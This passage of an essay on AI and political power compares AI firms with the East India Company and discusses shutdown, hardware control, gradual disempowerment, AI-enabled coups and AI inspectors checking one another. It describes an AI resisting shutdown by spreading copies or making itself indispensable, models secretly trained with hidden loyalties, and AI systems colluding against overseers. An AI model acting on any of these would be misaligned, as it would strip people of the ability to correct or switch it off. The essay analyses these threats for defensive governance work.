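It is therefore hard to argue that the industry bought the election. The spending could still influence politicians who want to avoid having $8 million spent against them, which election results don't measure. The East India Company had a more reliable kind of influence, since many of the members of Parliament voting on its future owned its shares and the Treasury needed its payments. AI companies could acquire the same kind of influence if public revenue and voters' savings came to depend on them, even if they stopped funding campaigns.

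All of this influence comes from people who own or run AI companies. AI systems themselves have so far had only slight influence on the rules that govern them.

### Speed, copies and dependence

Parliament could take 85 years because the Company was slow too. A letter took about six months to travel between London and Calcutta. In 1776 the directors accepted a resignation that Hastings's representative in London had offered on his behalf. Hastings heard about it the following year and refused to go. The delay frustrated the directors, but it slowed Hastings too, because he had to rely on the same ships.

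An AI system that worked a hundred times faster than a company would have as much working time during the four and a half years of the Standard Oil case as a company has in 450 years. It could not do 450 years of business, because it would still have to wait for people, factories and deliveries, but it could make plans, write software and copy itself without waiting for them.

Copying creates a problem that Parliament didn't face when it dissolved the East India Company, since no second Company remained in another country with the same staff and knowledge. To shut down an AI system that had spread beyond its developer's control, overseers would have to find every copy, because any they missed could make more. If there were 100 copies and overseers had a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This is a strong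 reason to act before copies spread, while one developer can still stop them all.

Dependence could prevent a shutdown even if the system were slow and existed in one place. A government deciding whether to switch off a dangerous system would probably compare two costs, and switch it off if:

probability of disaster × cost of disaster > cost of doing without the system

Suppose officials think a system has a 5% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $100 billion. If doing without it would cost $20 billion, they should switch it off. A few years later, hospitals, banks and power grids might rely on it, raising the cost of doing without it to $500 billion. The same comparison would then favour leaving it on, although the system would be no less dangerous. Pitt faced a choice of this kind in 1784, when he propped up the East India Company's dividend to avoid a panic.

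This could happen without the system planning it. People would adopt it because it was useful, then let their old skills and equipment go because keeping them was expensive. A system that did aim to avoid shutdown could make itself indispensable just by doing good work.

Overseers can make a shutdown less disruptive by maintaining a substitute, as NASA did when it hired two companies to carry astronauts. For AI, the substitute might be another developer's model or people who regularly practise doing the work. Another model would be cheaper, but it might share the flaw that made the shutdown necessary. Relying on people would be safer, but companies competing on price will be tempted to skip the practice, so regulators would probably have to require it for essential services.

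### Switching off the hardware

Many people answer these worries by pointing out that software runs on hardware, which people own and can switch off. An AI system has no equivalent of the East India Company's soldiers, who could march and forage for themselves. The most capable models run on expensive chips in large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide. This is a good answer for a system that runs only in its developer's data centres, because the ability to switch off the hardware gives overseers more direct control than Parliament ever had over the Company.

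To switch off an AI system, its overseers have to know which machines it is using and act before it copies itself elsewhere. The owners of those machines, who may live in different countries and profit from the system, have to cooperate, or someone has to be able to make them. People also have to be willing to accept the consequences. A government that could not do without the system would gain little from knowing how to switch it off. Switching off a whole data centre could also do a lot of damage, because its machines run other people's work.

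Some of the hardware may become harder to reach. PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission gave SpaceX permission to deploy a million satellites, which the company says would create data centres in space. Some scientists doubt the plan, and permission to launch satellites is a long way from a working data centre. If SpaceX built it, nobody could walk in and cut the power. Overseers would have to send commands by radio, as Viking 1's engineers did, or close the ground stations that connect the satellites to users. SpaceX would also own the rockets, the satellites and, through xAI, some of the models, so a government that wanted to switch off the data centres would need the cooperation of a company it already relied on.

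Physical control is therefore most useful if governments prepare for it early. They could require developers to report where their most capable models run, rehearse shutting them down, and show that essential services would survive a shutdown. They could also make permission to run such models expire, as the Company's charter did, and keep the term short. A developer would then need approval to continue, so delay would work against the developer instead of the regulator. Expiry dates don't guarantee careful review, since Parliament renewed the charter in 1853 after little debate, four years before the rebellion.

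Governments could also take over the data centres. In 1858 the Crown took over everything the East India Company had used to rule India, but Indians still had no vote on how it governed them, and a famine that began in 1876 killed millions. Anyone who proposes nationalising a powerful AI system also has to explain what would restrain the state that controlled it.

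## Checks on states and their dependence on human cooperation

A government that took over a powerful AI system would already control an army, a police force and prisons. Constitutional checks on that power work largely because a state needs many people to carry out its orders, and those people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would weaken the checks even if the constitution stayed the same.

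### From Hobbes to Madison

Hobbes thought people should not try to restrain the state. Without a common power to fear, he argued, people can't trust one another to keep agreements, so they live in constant fear of violence. To escape, they agree among themselves to obey a sovereign, who promises nothing in return and so can't break the agreement. Hobbes also argued that limits on a sovereign could never work. If a judge could punish the sovereign, the judge would be the real sovereign, and someone else would have to restrain the judge, and so on. Subjects could resist a sovereign who tried to kill them, and owed no obedience to one who could no longer protect them, but they had little other protection.

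In Federalist No. 51 (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, James Madison avoided Hobbes's endless series of judges by having the parts of government restrain one another. The president can veto Congress's bills. Congress can override a veto, refuse to provide money and remove the president. Judges, whom neither can easily dismiss, can rule against both. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote, meaning that officials would defend the powers of their own offices even if they cared little about liberty. He regarded elections as the main control on government and these arrangements as extra precautions. Federalism added another precaution, because the states kept their own governments, which could resist the national one.

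The design has worked in some hard cases. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to seize them, and he returned the mills the same day. The vote was six to three, although Truman and his fellow Democrat Franklin Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices.

The separation of powers works less well when officials are more loyal to something else, such as their party, than to their own branch. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that American politicians compete mainly as parties, so Congress does much less to restrain a president whose party controls it. A party with a large majority can also weaken the courts. Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 starting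 in 2012, which forced out about a tenth of them.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson doubt that clever constitutions are enough to secure liberty. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) argues that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society, meaning ordinary people's ability to organise and make demands. If the state is much stronger, it becomes despotic, and if society is much stronger, no state can keep order or provide services. In the narrow corridor between these extremes, state and society compete, and both grow stronger as a result. In ancient Athens, for example, reformers built a more capable state and also let citizens vote each year on whether to exile a powerful man for ten years.

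The main criticism of this theory is that it is hard to test. Nobody can measure the strength of a society directly, so it is tempting to infer that a country had a strong society because it ended up free. Critics also think the book gives too little weight to war and foreign rivals. But if the theory is even roughly right, a state that suddenly became much more capable would escape its citizens' control unless they gained power equally fast. AI could help both sides. Citizens can use it to study budgets and organise campaigns, but only the state would have armed drones.

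### People who can refuse

When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, it had no troops to enforce its decision. The ruling took effect because Truman obeyed it, and because he could expect trouble from officials, Congress and voters if he didn't.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how much depends on such people. The plotters were senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and on paper they commanded nearly every armed person in the country. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, went to the Russian parliament building and called for resistance, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it. Some tank crews joined him. Officers in the KGB's elite Alpha unit were unwilling to storm the building, and the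 attack never took place. On the third day the defence minister withdrew his troops and the coup collapsed.

Governments can sometimes replace people who refuse orders. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Soldiers may also stand aside for reasons other than conscience. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that most officers try to avoid fighting each other, and so join whichever side they expect to win. Even so, a plotter has to persuade many people that the coup will succeed, and any of them may decide that it won't.

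Employees provide a similar check inside companies, where managers usually can't commit fraud without help. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that outsiders or employees exposed, employees accounted for 17%, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, for 7%. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed after exposing the fraud.

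A government also needs people's money. About 84% of US federal revenue in 2024 came from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. Officials who want that revenue have reason to care whether people have jobs, skills and enough trust in the government to pay without being forced. If this need helps keep governments responsive, governments with another source of income should be less responsive, which we can check by looking at governments with oil revenue.

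### Oil income and democracy

A government that owns a large oil field can pay its bills without taxing its citizens much. It can also buy support and pay for large security forces. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy because of its oil. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers.

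Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Many oil states had autocratic rulers before anyone found oil, so comparing them with other countries can mislead. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

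Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that for most of this period foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments in developing countries took control of it only in the 1970s. When Andersen and Ross analysed Haber and Menaldo's data for the years after that, the harmful effect reappeared.

I find this reply fairly convincing, because Ross's explanation requires the government to receive the money. Oil income probably helps autocrats stay in power more than it destroys established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since many of the countries likely to earn the most from it are democracies. But if the effect depends on who receives the income, nationalising the AI industry would increase the danger. Oil also can't do the work of soldiers and officials,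 so even the richest oil state needs them, while a state with sufficiently capable AI might need very few.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. It starts from the claim that these systems mostly serve people, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence the systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of the systems can run without human work. Even an autocrat who wants a productive economy has to educate people, and the paper argues that this education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

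If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly every job, companies that insist on human workers will lose business to companies that don't, and governments that insist on human officials and soldiers will fear falling behind their rivals. Each replacement may be sensible, but together they would remove institutions' reasons to serve people. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less to gain from schools. If machines do the policing, there are fewer officers who could refuse an order, and better surveillance lets the government stop protests before they grow. Elections may continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

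All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, so aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not prevent it. Using one institution to correct another may not work either. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. People would then depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped depending on them.

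Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people are rich but decide very little, from a severe one, in which they can't compete with AI for land and energy and struggle to survive. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, requiring people to oversee critical ones, and giving citizens AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade them the more valuable the forbidden uses are. They know of no plausible plan for stopping the process.

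Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts much of this but denies that everyone would lose power. Wages might disappear, but some people would still own the companies and AI systems and receive the income. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal authority. If AI were well aligned, truthful AI advisers far cleverer than these leaders would warn them that they were losing control. A few dozen people in a few countries and companies could then agree to stop. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among very few people. He guesses that a world in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

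Formal authority can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. However, English kings noticed that they were losing power, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to settle the matter. Davidson's reply seems right about presidents and major shareholders, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else, since he agrees that states could stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need.

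Davidson also thinks people could deal with the problem as it emerged, when they would know much more and have AI to help. That works for problems that get easier to fix as they become clearer, but in this case people would be losing the ability to strike or withhold taxes while they were learning why it mattered. Parliament understood the East India Company's abuses fairly early but still took 85 years to remove it from power.

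Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive and consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in such different ways that a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

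This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast. But the Hollywood strike worked because studios still needed writers, and the British government used soldiers to suppress the machine-breakers. Resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need the people resisting. Jedlička's argument therefore supports acting early more than it supports expecting events to correct themselves.

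### AI-enabled coups

Davidson worries more about a deliberate threat. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove plotters' need for human cooperation, a need that has defeated them in the past. They identify three ways this could happen.

A head of state could insist on military and police systems that obey him personally, then order them to ignore an election result or a court. He wouldn't have to persuade anyone to follow the order. Someone at an AI company could also secretly train a model to serve them. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on, and the government might later install these systems in its own army. The remaining danger is a large lead in capability, because a company's leaders could privately use AI equal to many thousands of experts in hacking, weapons design and political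 strategy, and few employees would need to know.

The paper's main remedy is to prevent any small group from directing the most capable systems alone. Developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier.

A coup carried out with AI would still need physical force, and robots that could hold a capital city don't yet exist in large numbers. Plotters would also face rival companies, other governments and an angry population with similar AI. These are strong reasons to doubt that such a coup is imminent, but they weaken as armies automate. They also don't apply to an elected leader who already commands the army and only wants to stay in office.

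AI could also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. A soldier may obey one because he is afraid of prison, as Xu's successors may have been, but a model has no family or pension to protect. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed.

An AI system could refuse to help without resisting anyone who wanted to correct it or switch it off, just as most of the soldiers who defeated the 1991 coup simply did nothing. This matters because people who want AI to stay under human control may worry about training it to disobey. The more serious difficulty is that whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. The Soviet plotters could not retrain the Alpha unit overnight, but if one model ran every drone in an army, a single successful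 change to it would make the whole force comply.

### AI systems as checks on one another

If people can no longer check the most capable AI systems, perhaps other AI systems can. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the science fiction writer David Brin argued that people have only ever restrained the powerful by making them compete, as rival politicians, lawyers and companies do. He argued that AI systems with separate identities and reputations could gain by exposing one another's misconduct. One model might propose a plan, another look for faults in it and a third monitor both, much as Congress, the courts and the president check one another.

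Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems would find it better to cooperate with each other than with people. They might be able to inspect one another's code and make binding agreements that people could not join or understand. In his view, a group of such systems would probably behave like a single agent, however carefully people tried to set its members against each other.

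The history of American parties supports this objection, since a shared interest led politicians to cooperate across branches that Madison had designed as rivals. AI systems could likewise share an interest in escaping human control. Madison's officials also had a reason to keep people free that AI inspectors might lack, because as citizens they would have to live under any tyranny they helped to create.

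Eric Drexler answered the objection in *Applying Superintelligence without Collusion* (2022). He argued that a conspiracy among AI systems is fragile because every member has to keep cooperating. People can make that cooperation harder, he argued, by using many systems with different designs and training, giving them different information and roles, and preventing them from communicating privately or remembering earlier dealings. A system asked to find faults in a plan would then have little way of knowing whether the plan's author was an ally.

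Inspectors who are individually unreliable can make a good check together if they decide independently. Suppose ten AI inspectors see evidence of a plot, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 70%, the same as with one inspector.

In practice, inspectors would fall between these cases. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and some developers train their models on other models' output. Overseers could measure the problem by planting evidence of misconduct and seeing how many inspectors report it, though a model that recognised the test might report only the planted cases. These checks are probably worth having for systems near today's level. For superintelligence, Drexler's conditions would have to hold against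 systems much better than people at finding ways around them, and people would need a way to judge between the systems when they disagreed.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep making the important decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Runciman uses the same word for people's earlier transfer of power to states and companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said people should keep control of the future.

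Mills connected the view to earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said faster decisions would not justify autocracy. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans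 to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

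Davidson makes a serious case for the view that Amodei rejects. He argues that if AI is aligned, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. His argument depends on knowing that the AI is aligned and on agreeing about whom it should be aligned with. If people are wrong about either, they might be unable to reverse the decision.

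Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for cars and cancer drugs, but is much less clear inside a government. Guarding a border, auditing a ministry and counting votes are all tasks. A state could automate them all without deciding to let AI govern, and end up with nobody able to refuse an order. To prevent that, legislators would have to reserve some jobs for people even where AI did them better, particularly jobs that involve using force, prosecuting suspects or running elections. This would have drawbacks, including mistakes that a machine would have avoided.

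### No authority above states

A government that reserved military jobs for people would worry about rivals that didn't. No authority above states can make them all accept the same limit. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he thought this did less harm than lawlessness among individuals because kings protected their subjects' work.

The problem is most direct with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a soldier who might refuse. In November 2026, members of a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to discuss rules for them. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an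 agreement. The members agreed to work on possible rules for another two years without deciding whether they would be binding. Brazil's ambassador said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Some observers want willing countries to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 countries joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

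Fear of foreign armies is a much weaker reason for automating the police, the courts or the counting of votes than for automating the military. A country could require human officers to make arrests and human officials to certify elections without giving a rival any military advantage. Its citizens could demand this whatever the outcome of arms control talks in Geneva, and they would be most likely to succeed while their government still needed their work and taxes.
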